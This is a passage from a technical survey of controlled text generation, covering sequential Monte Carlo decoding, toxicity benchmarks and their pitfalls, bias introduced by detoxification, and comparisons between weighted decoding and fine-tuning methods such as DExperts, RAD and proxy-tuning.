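The sum in step 3 normally requires a score for every token in the vocabulary. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, the method of Lipkin and colleagues, avoids this for yes-or-no constraints. As described earlier, it draws tokens from the base model and removes the ones that fail until one passes. To estimate the sum, it then carries on drawing until a token passes for a second time. The estimate is

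(1 − total probability of the tokens rejected before the first pass) / (1 + number of tokens rejected in both rounds)

Suppose a single forbidden token has a probability of 0.6, so the true sum is 0.4. The estimate is 1 if both rounds pass immediately (16% of the time), 0.5 if the forbidden token turns up in the second round (24%), and 0.2 if it turns up in the first (60%). Any single estimate can be far off, but the average is exactly 0.4, and SMC only needs estimates that are right on average.

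The next table compares this method, run with five particles, with a simpler SMC run with ten. The simpler SMC draws tokens from the base model and checks each one afterwards. The "token by token" column gives results for enforcing the constraint without correcting the weights. The base model is again Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Base model | Token by token | Simpler SMC | SMC with adaptive weighted rejection |
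|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.596 | 0.608 |
| JSON documents | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.866 | 0.903 |
| Planning goals | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| Molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.549 | 0.568 |
| Pattern matching | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.796 | 0.990 |

Correcting the weights improves results on the first three tasks but has no effect on the last two. Lipkin and colleagues explain that for molecules and patterns, the check accepts a prefix only if some valid continuation exists, so the decoder cannot reach a dead end. The decoder could still overuse one kind of opening, as in the A and B example, but the pattern test measures only whether a string matches, so it would not detect this. The added time also varies. A database query took 5.33 seconds instead of 1.07, with a gain of four percentage points, while a planning goal took 2.62 seconds instead of 0.77 and its accuracy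 nearly tripled.

### Twist functions

A program can check hard constraints, but attributes such as sentiment need a learned scorer. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trains scorers called twist functions. A twist function gives each prefix a number, and SMC multiplies the base model's probability of the prefix by that number to decide which partial texts to copy. For an attribute, the best twist is the control likelihood of the prefix, so FUDGE's classifier is also a twist function.

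A twist can steer the choice of tokens, as in weighted decoding, and it can also set the weights for resampling. In both cases, the final weight uses the actual classifier's score for the finished text, so SMC can correct the twist's earlier errors, provided that some of the particles survived them. Using P(c|x)^λ in the final weight also gives the correct whole-text target at control strengths other than 1.

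Zhao and colleagues propose contrastive twist learning, a training method that raises the twist on prefixes of texts that have the attribute and lowers it on prefixes that the current twist favours, until the two groups have the same distribution at every prefix length. If the attribute is too rare to supply examples, the method uses weighted samples from the partly trained system instead.

As a test of finding rare bad behaviour, they first tried to get a tiny children's story model to write stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Plain rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of drafts, and importance weighting with drafts from the base model generally found no qualifying story. SMC with learned twists came close to the exact distribution when it had enough particles. When the twists also steered the choice of tokens, it needed orders of magnitude fewer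 particles, and resampling made no visible difference. This suggests that ordinary weighted decoding with a good forward-looking scorer leaves little for SMC to correct.

Their second set of tests measures how far single texts, steered token by token without resampling, diverge from the whole-text target. The table gives the KL divergence in nats, averaged over texts from the target. The tasks are to generate toxic stories, one-star reviews with GPT-2 Medium, and 15 tokens that lead up to a given 10-token ending. PPO and DPG both fine-tune the model towards the same target.

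| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Leading up to a given ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| FUDGE | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| Fine-tuning with PPO | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |
| Fine-tuning with DPG | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |

The measure favours contrastive twists and DPG, because both are trained to minimise it. When the average is taken over the decoder's own texts instead, PPO was the closest on toxic stories, but FUDGE still came last both there and on the given endings. The gap is small for broad attributes with any of these methods, but large when the text must lead to one specific ending. These models were small even by 2024 standards, and larger ones may give different figures.

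### Looking ahead without training

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues estimate the future factor without a trained scorer. Their program samples several continuations of a prefix and averages their rewards. Doing this for every particle at every step would be slow, so the main SMC stage omits this estimate. The program uses it only after resampling, to repair duplicates with a low reward. It proposes a new version of their last few blocks, samples continuations of both versions, and is more likely to accept the new one if its continuations have higher rewards. Replacing duplicates also restores some of the variety lost in resampling. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the full system scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 87.8% on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and beat fine-tuning with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO.

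*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) compares sequential Monte Carlo with FUDGE on a current task. Llama 3.1 8B had to continue a conversation while using between one and six grammatical constructions that a learner of English should practise. The FUDGE and fine-tuning texts came from an earlier study, and GPT-5-nano judged them again together with the new texts. The table shows the percentage of requested constructions that appeared.

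| Method | One construction | Six constructions | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 70.6 | 42.0 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.0 | 44.7 | 56.2 |
| FUDGE | 81.6 | 65.3 | 69.1 |
| SMC, 4 particles | 79.8 | 60.3 | 67.5 |
| SMC, 8 particles | 82.5 | 66.7 | 71.6 |
| SMC, 32 particles | 86.6 | 68.2 | 78.1 |

SMC outperforms FUDGE once it uses eight particles, and adding more improves it further. The sampler may not account for the whole improvement, because the two systems use different scorers. FUDGE used a classifier trained for each construction, while SMC used short programs that GPT-5.4 wrote from a few hand-coded examples. One example looks for "enjoy" and then checks that a verb ending in "-ing" depends on it. McCurdy and colleagues wrote the examples and revised GPT-5.4's programs for eight constructions by hand. Speed limits how many particles a user can run. In a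 related test with 32 particles, the same model wrote 60 words per minute, slower than the 70 to 90 that learners read.

### How many samples it takes

Loula and colleagues note that the number of texts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the proposal. That number is roughly e raised to the divergence. For one-star reviews, the divergence is 0.47 nats, so a couple of texts are enough. For the given endings, contrastive twists have a divergence of 8.87 nats and need about 7,000 texts, while FUDGE has a divergence of 19.85 nats and needs about 400 million. Adding particles therefore works well when the divergence is small, but it is impractical when the divergence is large, and a better proposal then helps far more.

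Resampling softens this dependence, because each step has to bridge only part of the distance. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that the error of SMC with N particles is at most

√(H² · C · (E + 1) / N)

Here H is the number of steps, C is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any one token, and E measures the scorer's error on prefixes. To keep this guarantee, a text twice as long needs four times as many particles. The formula is more useful for showing which quantities affect N than for choosing N. With 100 steps, C = 10 and E = 1, it requires 20 million particles to guarantee an error of 0.1, while the experiments above used ten. Golowich and colleagues show that when SMC draws from the base model, it needs at least on the order of √H particles even if the scorer is perfect, so some growth with length is unavoidable.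 Choosing tokens directly with a perfect scorer would require only one text.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) presents an algorithm that sometimes deletes the latest token and tries again, because a learned scorer's small errors can build up over a long text. This controls the build-up using only one text, but the number of steps grows with the square of the text's length, and the steps cannot run in parallel as SMC's particles can.

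Approximating the target more closely can improve answers, but does not always. In Loula and colleagues' tests, the methods that approximated the target best also scored best. Golowich and colleagues found that SMC with 32 particles beat choosing the best of 32 complete answers on most MATH500 problems, but that scorers further from the ideal often gave higher accuracy. One possible reason is that a mathematics test accepts any correct solution, so a decoder that always writes the same correct solution gets full marks even though it is far from the target distribution, as the first scorer in the A and B example did.

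Adding more particles cannot correct errors made by the classifier that judges the finished texts. Suppose 1% of the base model's texts are truly polite, and the classifier accepts all of them but also accepts 2% of the rest. Even a perfect sampler, which draws only from the accepted texts, would then produce a polite text only about a third of the time.

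## Measuring control, fluency and side effects

The earlier figures for prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 come from the standard test of detoxification, which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues introduced in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020). They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores each continuation from 0 to 1. Studies of steering often use only the prompts that score below 0.5, to measure how often a model produces toxic text when the prompt isn't toxic.

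Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. In 2020, GPT-2 Small had an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 on non-toxic prompts and a toxicity probability of 48%. The much larger GPT-3 did no better, at 0.52 and 50%.

These figures can be near half even when few of the models' texts are toxic. If each continuation has a 3% chance of being toxic, independently of the others, the chance that all 25 are harmless is 0.97²⁵, or 47%, so at least one is toxic 53% of the time.

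| Chance that one text is toxic | At least one in 5 | At least one in 25 | At least one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 53% | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 7% | 26% |

Results with different numbers of continuations are therefore not comparable. HELM, a broad benchmark of language models, uses the same prompts but only five continuations for each (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023, *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*).

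The share of continuations that are toxic also can't be calculated from the toxicity probability alone. GPT-2's toxicity probability of 48% would mean that 2.6% of its continuations were toxic if every prompt carried the same risk. But it could also mean that 48% of prompts always led to toxic text and the rest never did, in which case 48% of continuations would be toxic. HELM uses the share itself as its main measure, which distinguishes these cases.

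Classifier errors accumulate too. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, a model that never writes anything toxic still gets a toxicity probability of 22%. Short continuations make such errors more likely. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, note that 20 tokens can be too few to judge a text by, and that a hard cut-off can reduce a harmless word to a fragment that looks like an insult. They found that the classifier and human raters tended to agree more on longer continuations. Perspective was also built for comments written by people. Gehman and colleagues checked 100 human texts and 100 GPT-2 texts, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the human texts but only 80% of GPT-2's.

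### What a toxicity score means

Gehman and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues both read the score as a probability, so that 0.9 would mean a 90% chance that people find the text toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) disputes this, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a data set that was half toxic and half harmless. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance only on data with that balance, and the chance falls as toxic text becomes rarer. It is 22% if 3% of a model's texts are toxic, and less than 3% if steering reduces the rate to 0.3%.

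Welbl and colleagues found that, for strongly detoxified models, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Many of these continuations mentioned a minority group. In the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations with a score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Some of Perspective's mistakes have simpler causes, such as negation. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that handling negation separately lowered the toxicity score by more than 30% for over 250 of 418 negated comments.

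### Old scores and the end of Perspective

Jigsaw has retrained the classifier several times, often without announcing it. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" had dropped from 0.78 to 0.02. They also rescored the stored texts of 37 models on HELM. The share of toxic texts changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank as a result. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place although its texts were the same.

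Rescoring the same texts later usually lowered their toxicity scores, so a new method looks better than it is if its developers compare its new scores with older published scores for other methods. UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022, had a published average maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but the same texts scored 23.6% a few months later. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all texts in a comparison at the same time and publishing them with the scoring date.

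This will soon be impossible with Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026.

No single classifier has taken its place, and Hartmann and colleagues find faults with all the main candidates. Detoxify is open, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and tends to label profanity toxic regardless of intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, so the same problem could recur. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have downloadable weights and take their definition of harm from a prompt, which makes them flexible but means that two teams using different prompts measure different things.

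Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets, which they advise using only to compare with past work. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or fixed versions of calibrated open-weight classifiers. Anyone who uses a language model as the judge should publish its prompt and settings.

### When the scorer and the evaluator agree on a mistake

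A steered decoder favors text that its scorer rates highly, including text that the scorer rates highly by mistake. An evaluator trained on similar data may make the same mistake and count the text as a success. For example, if both learned from film reviews that "moving" is praise, the decoder could write about moving house and the evaluator could rate the text as positive.

The sentiment results for DExperts carry this risk because Liu and colleagues trained its experts on the same set of film reviews used to train the classifier that judged the output. The shared data probably do not explain all of DExperts' lead over GeDi, though, given the retraining test and the human ratings described earlier.

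Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar loop for toxicity, in which researchers label training text with Perspective and then use Perspective to grade the resulting model. They cite DExperts as an example, but it only partly fits. Liu and colleagues did grade the output with Perspective, but they trained the toxicity experts on comments that people had labelled. They used Perspective to select training text only for a fine-tuned baseline model. Some overlap remains because the human-labelled comments came from a Jigsaw competition, and such data sets usually follow the labelling scheme behind Perspective.

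### Perplexity and diversity

Perplexity is the usual measure of fluency, but repetition lowers it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 Large to measure the perplexity of 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. The average was 412, and it fell to 4.8 after they repeated the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times. A few extreme values inflate the first average, but perplexity fell for every passage.

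In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that each time a phrase repeats, the model assigns a higher probability to another repetition, so a loop soon becomes highly predictable and has low perplexity. They argue that good text should have a perplexity close to that of human writing, not the lowest possible one. The perplexity of human continuations of the same prompts is therefore a better target.

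Perplexity can be a misleading measure of fluency even when a newer model computes it. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports that perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B did not match the coherence of steered text, probably because repetitive text had low perplexity. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) likewise describes looping output with surprisingly low perplexity.

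The short texts in the standard toxicity test also make perplexity hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that well-written passages of fewer than 25 tokens had widely varying perplexities, mostly between 100 and 1,000. Removing the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280, and a continuation that stops after 20 tokens usually has no final punctuation. A few bad texts can also distort an average. Liu and colleagues traced PPLM's average perplexity of 142 in their sentiment test to occasional continuations with extreme values, so a median would better represent its typical output.

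Diversity scores can detect loops. The most common, Dist-n, extends the earlier measure of distinct word pairs to sequences of n words. But nonsense can also score highly, and a list of unrelated words would get a perfect score. When PPLM steered towards positive sentiment, its Dist-1 was 0.62, compared with 0.58 for unsteered GPT-2, although its perplexity was almost five times as high. Loops lower both perplexity and diversity, while nonsense raises both, so the two measures together can detect either failure. Neither detects a fluent continuation that changes the subject.

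### Who loses when toxicity falls

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested how detoxification affects harmless text by and about minority groups. They applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium: GeDi (a form of weighted decoding), PPLM, choosing the least toxic of ten outputs, and fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. They measured how well the steered models predicted non-toxic tweets. Some tweets were in African-American English, some expressed the same content in what the paper calls White-Aligned English, and others mentioned minority groups.

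PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Before steering, perplexity was already about three times as high on the African-American English tweets as on their White-Aligned versions. Strong GeDi steering raised this ratio to almost 400. The ratio overstates the practical effect, because a single word that steering makes almost impossible can raise perplexity enormously. At GeDi's default strength of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues had to use 0.3 to compare GeDi with the other methods.

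Crowdworkers compared each method's continuations with those of the unsteered model on 50 prompts in African-American English and 50 in White-Aligned English. Every method reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower on the African-American English prompts. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often on these prompts as on the White-Aligned ones. The sample is small, and training the scorer on online comments rather than tweets may have lowered quality in both dialects.

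Welbl and colleagues studied a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters, but did not test any method that reweights tokens. They trained new models after removing documents with high Perspective scores from the training text. They also tried PPLM and a filter that sampled up to four drafts and stopped at the first one a separate classifier labeled harmless. All three methods reduced toxicity as measured by both human raters and Perspective.

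The strictest training filter kept 22% of the documents. The resulting model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. But the shares of continuations that raters found comprehensible, grammatical or consistent with the prompt each changed by at most four percentage points.

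The loss of predictive accuracy was also uneven. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but afterwards it did worse on those about women. Accuracy also fell more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for those in White-Aligned English.

A filter can introduce a large bias while barely changing a model's loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity). Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss on a text of n tokens by at most −(ln ε)/n. A filter that discards 99% of texts about women would therefore raise the loss on a 100-token text by no more than 0.046 nats. The same limit holds for exact weighted decoding at λ = 1, with P(c|x) in place of ε. A large gap in loss between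 groups is a warning sign, but the model may have almost stopped writing about one group even when the gap is small.

### Biased labels or the method itself?

Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the training labels. Crowdworkers who do not know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and many toxic comments mention the minority they attack. A scorer trained on such comments learns to treat the dialect and the names of these groups as signs of toxicity. The problem appeared with both training and decoding methods, so no single technique seems to be the cause.

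Welbl and colleagues provide some support for this. For the model trained with the strictest filter, the toxicity probability measured by Perspective was 22% on prompts in African-American English and 14% on prompts in White-Aligned English. Human raters found no clear difference. But neither study repeated its experiments with corrected labels, so neither measured how much of the harm the labels caused. Removing 78% of the training documents may also have harmed the filtered model regardless of which documents they were.

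Weighted decoding can make the effect of biased labels much worse as the control strength λ increases. Suppose biased labels lower the control likelihood of a harmless word from 0.90 to 0.85. At λ = 1, the word loses about 6% of its relative probability. At λ = 30, it loses 82%.

### A sound evaluation

A fair test of a steering method needs more than one automatic score:

1. Use the same prompts, sampling settings and number of continuations for every method, including the unsteered model. Let sentences finish. Report the share of single texts that are toxic along with the toxicity probability.
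2. Score all texts, including those from older methods, with one fixed version of a classifier that did not learn from the scorer's training data. Record the version, threshold and date.
3. Ask people to rate a sample without telling them which method wrote each text. Because toxic texts are rare, choose extra ones with high scores and correct for this afterwards. If the top 2% of scores supply half the sample, each of those texts should count 0.04 times and each of the others 1.96 times. The low-scoring half matters too, since it shows what the classifier missed.
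4. Report toxicity, fluency and relevance separately by dialect and by the groups that the text mentions. Matched prompts that express the same content in two dialects make the comparison fairer, and some raters should know the dialect well. Welbl and colleagues had 100 texts per dialect and model, which left standard errors of up to four percentage points, so small differences need larger samples.
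5. Test the whole task that the system is for. A support assistant should still solve the customer's problem, and a translation should keep its meaning. Perplexity and diversity can flag a breakdown but cannot replace this test.
6. Run the sweep over control strengths described earlier for every method, and plot separate curves for the groups in step 4. Compare methods at equal toxicity or equal quality, because a single setting can make a method look safer only because it steers harder.

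## Choosing between weighted decoding and fine-tuning

Weighted decoding by a reward and fine-tuning with a KL penalty aim at the same distribution over texts, as shown earlier. The choice between them depends on how close each comes to that distribution in practice, what resources it needs, and how much the developer may want to change later. Many of the direct comparisons date from 2021 to 2023 and use GPT-2, so their figures are out of date. Their designs are still worth studying because small differences in the methods' training data decided several of the results.

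### Detoxifying GPT-2 in 2021

Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with a fine-tuned model on the standard toxicity test, using 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The fine-tuned model was GPT-2 Large trained further on about 150,000 web documents, the 2% of a large collection that Perspective scored as least toxic. DExperts left GPT-2 Large unchanged and steered it with λ = 2. Its expert was trained on 1.4 million non-toxic comments and its anti-expert on 160,000 toxic ones. In the table, toxicity probability is again the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25.

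| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 0.464 | 40.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 32.4 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.118 | 38.2 |

The toxicity probability of DExperts with large experts was just over a third of the further-trained model's, and its perplexity was almost the same. GeDi was also less toxic than the further-trained model, but its perplexity was nearly twice as high.

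The second row helps explain the gap. The non-toxic expert is a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, and on its own it was barely less toxic than the original. It became far more useful once the decoder compared it with an anti-expert. Both fine-tuned models in the table learned only from acceptable text, so nothing in their training marked toxic words as something to avoid. The test is therefore clearer evidence for the value of toxic examples than for any advantage of reweighting over training.

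Crowdworkers also compared DExperts with four other methods, judging 240 pairs of continuations for each, or 960 in total, with three people rating each pair. In every comparison, they rated the DExperts continuation less toxic more often than the other method's. The margin over unsteered GPT-2 was ten percentage points, and the two were equally fluent. This margin is much smaller than the fall from 0.520 to 0.128 because the raters compared single continuations, and most of GPT-2's are harmless to begin with.

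DExperts matched GeDi in the experiment with about 650 toxic comments, which needed only about three minutes of training on one graphics card. Liu and colleagues did not train the fine-tuned baseline on a similarly small set, so it is unclear how much of this efficiency is specific to DExperts.

### RAD against models trained with rewards

A fairer comparison for weighted decoding is a model whose training penalises toxic text. In 2023, Deng and Raffel compared RAD with two such models, both based on GPT-2 Large. One was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a model's weights to increase its reward. The other was trained with Quark, a 2022 method that trains a model on texts tagged with their scores, so that it can later generate text when given the best tag. The RAD results here use 20 candidates per token.

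| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 0.257 | 11.3 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 14.3 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 12.5 |
| RAD, λ = 30 | 0.026 | 12.7 |
| RAD, λ = 100 | 0.005 | 13.7 |

The toxicity results show at most that RAD and Quark are roughly equal. RAD's reported toxicity matches Quark's at λ = 30 and is well below it at λ = 100, but the two methods were not scored with the same version of Perspective. Deng and Raffel rescored the other methods' texts with the 2023 version but copied the figures for PPO and Quark from an earlier paper, because both had used Perspective's score as the training reward and a new version would have produced different models. Rescoring lowered the toxicity probability of DExperts from 0.128 to 0.021 and that of the further-trained model from 0.360 to 0.093, so Quark's texts would probably have scored lower too. However, PPO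 and Quark had the advantage of being graded by the classifier they had trained on. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either.

Readers can use perplexity to compare RAD's fluency with that of PPO and Quark, whose baseline is similar, but not with that of the older methods. Deng and Raffel list GeDi at 60.0 and DExperts at 32.4, the same values as in the 2021 table, where unsteered GPT-2 scored 25.5 instead of 11.3.

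The trained models did better on sentiment. When the task was to continue negative prompts positively, Quark succeeded in 46.6% of cases with a perplexity of 14.5. RAD passed that rate only at λ = 40, where it succeeded in 48.4% of cases with a perplexity of 19.2. The gap was much wider when the task was to continue positive prompts negatively. Quark left 27.5% of the continuations positive, with a perplexity of 14.7. RAD came close, at 28.8%, only with 50 candidates and λ = 60, which raised its perplexity to 40.1. RAD is limited to the candidates it is given, whereas training can change which words are probable.

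PPO and Quark had again used the evaluator, here a sentiment classifier, during training. RAD had not, but its scorer was trained partly on SST-2, the film-review data used to train that classifier, so RAD had some of the same advantage.

### Controlled Decoding against PPO and DPO

Mudgal and colleagues avoided some of these problems by giving every method the same base model, PaLM 2-XXS, and the same reward. They measured how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the base model. The fine-tuning methods were PPO, DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with a different safeguard against overfitting. They ran each of these several times with different penalties, and trained DPO and IPO on fresh pairs of answers from the model being trained, which usually works better than using a fixed set.

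With reply length as the reward, token-by-token steering gave a better trade-off than all three trained models, and blockwise CD-Q did better still. On helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token steering had no clear advantage over training, but blockwise CD-Q did much better than PPO and IPO. Blockwise CD-Q also beat IPO on summaries of Reddit posts.

The comparison measured KL divergence in a way that did not favour Controlled Decoding. It used the trade-off over whole texts, which PPO, DPO and IPO directly optimise. For the blockwise methods, Mudgal and colleagues used an upper bound on the divergence, so the true value may be smaller.

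They also claim that blockwise selection can match the reward of best-of-K with a K up to ten times smaller. Their example is the length test described earlier, where blockwise selection with K = 6 matched best-of-K with K = 50. Both methods generate about K times as many tokens as the answer contains, so the smaller K cuts the number of tokens generated to roughly an eighth. In the helpfulness and summary tests, blockwise selection never matched best-of-K.

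A fine-tuned model needs to generate only one answer, though, and the comparison by KL divergence doesn't account for this difference in computation. Mudgal and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the DPO model also generated K complete answers and the reward model picked the best. On length, blockwise CD-Q did better at K = 4, 8 and 16, and its lead grew with K. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they tested only K = 4 and applied both blockwise and whole-answer selection to the DPO model. The two methods performed equally well.

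Combining fine-tuning with weighted decoding may be more useful than choosing between them. Mudgal and colleagues used the CD-Q scorer, without retraining it, to steer a model already fine-tuned with DPO. At a total KL divergence of 5 nats, half of it from DPO, this combination with K = 8 had about the same win rate as blockwise CD-Q on the original model with K = 32. Fine-tuning the model once therefore reduced the sampling needed for every later answer by three-quarters.

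### Applying a small model's fine-tuning to a large one

Two other methods fine-tune only a small model and add the effect to a large one during decoding:

new logits = z_large + λ(z_tuned − z_untuned)

Here z_tuned and z_untuned are the small model's logits after and before fine-tuning. This is the DExperts formula, with the fine-tuned small model as the expert and the untuned one as the anti-expert. The usual setting is λ = 1.

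Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call the method emulated fine-tuning. The log-ratio between a fine-tuned model and its original acts as a reward, and they apply the small pair's reward to the large model. In their example, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model favours places as answers but can't identify the right one. The small untuned model gives high probabilities to the right city, a wrong city and his year of birth. Dividing the chat model's probabilities by the untuned model's leaves a preference for places over years. The large untuned model has learned the facts but doesn't reliably answer the question asked, so multiplying its probabilities by this ratio favours the correct city.

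*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested the same formula more widely under the name proxy-tuning. Liu, who was also first author on DExperts, and her team used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version to steer the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Meta's own 70-billion-parameter chat model provides the comparison with direct fine-tuning.

| Test (%) | 70B untuned | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
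|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88.1% of the gap between the untuned and the chat model on average, and 91.1% when the large model had 13 billion parameters. Results varied widely by task. At 70 billion parameters, proxy-tuning closed 53% of the gap in arithmetic and 121% in open answers to misleading questions, where it beat direct fine-tuning.

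The untuned model is also a low baseline, because someone who has the 7-billion-parameter chat model could use it directly and already get most of the performance shown in the last column. Measured from that model, proxy-tuning gained 5.5 of the 7.9 points available in following instructions, but only 9.0 of 28.8 in arithmetic and 3.3 of 12.4 on the multiple-choice test.

Mitchell and colleagues measured gains this way, from the small chat model to the large one, so their main figure being lower than 88% does not mean a worse result. Across the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, emulated fine-tuning captured nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy. The gain in helpfulness was smaller, and seemed to depend more on the size of the fine-tuned model than on that of the untuned one. GPT-4 scored both qualities. Its judgments of whether an answer contained a factual error matched crowdworkers'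 only 61% of the time, but when Mitchell and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements, they judged GPT-4 correct in 77%.

Proxy-tuning was weakest at programming. Its small expert, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained on code, solved 68.9% of the problems in one test when given ten attempts at each. Steering the 70-billion-parameter model with this expert raised the large model's score from 62.0% to 70.7%, while direct training on code raised it to 89.2%. In three of the four combinations of model size and coding test, the steered large model did worse than the small expert alone. To explain this, Liu and colleagues rearrange the formula as the small expert plus the difference between the large and small untuned models. They suggest that this difference reflects general knowledge, which may be of little help to a model that has already specialised in code.

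Proxy-tuning needs two passes through the small model for every token. By parameter count, that adds about 20% to the work of a 70-billion-parameter model but more than doubles that of a 13-billion-parameter one. Speculative decoding can recover some of the time. Mitchell and colleagues had the small chat model draft several tokens and then checked them against the full formula, which raised the speed from about 6 tokens per second to between 14 and 15 without changing the output. On one of the two question sets, the 70-billion-parameter chat model wrote 9.3 tokens per second without drafting, which could have sped it up too.

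Like DExperts, the method needs the large model's logits and a shared vocabulary. Liu and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5 through an interface that returned only the five most probable tokens and could not continue a partly written answer, so they could test it only on multiple-choice questions. With a small expert trained on recent news articles, GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about current events rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

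### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The most direct recent evidence comes from Berdoz and colleagues (2026), who compared ways of decoding from the same DPO-trained models. Besides the reward-model scores described earlier, they collected 502 judgements from 40 people on the output of a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Participants preferred the researchers' method, alignment-aware decoding, to greedy decoding from the DPO model in 58.7% of cases.

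A higher reward score also doesn't guarantee that people will prefer the output. On the preference data used for that study, emulated fine-tuning had an average reward of 10.0 and greedy decoding 8.5, but people ranked greedy decoding slightly higher.

The advantage also varied between models. On OLMo 2, an open model with full fine-tuning, alignment-aware decoding beat greedy decoding in 71.5% of comparisons at 7 billion parameters and 75.2% at 13 billion, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. On a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on one of the preference sets, it won only 44%. Results were mixed on models trained with PPO instead of DPO. The method also depends on fine-tuning, because the ratio it uses can't be computed without a DPO model.

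In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with AdaSearch, a form of blockwise selection. AdaSearch draws more candidates for early blocks than for later ones, for example six, three, two and one instead of three for each. The researchers chose this schedule because the start of an answer often determines the direction of the rest. In a check on 50 prompts, the variance in reward between candidates was 46% lower for the second block than for the first.

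AdaSearch outperformed fine-tuning at writing positive film reviews in a test on four models of about seven or eight billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. GPT-4.1 compared each method's text with the original model's. AdaSearch won between 84% and 93% of these comparisons, and the fine-tuned models won between 52% and 63%. AdaSearch also beat DPO, a fine-tuning method, on harmlessness with both models tested.

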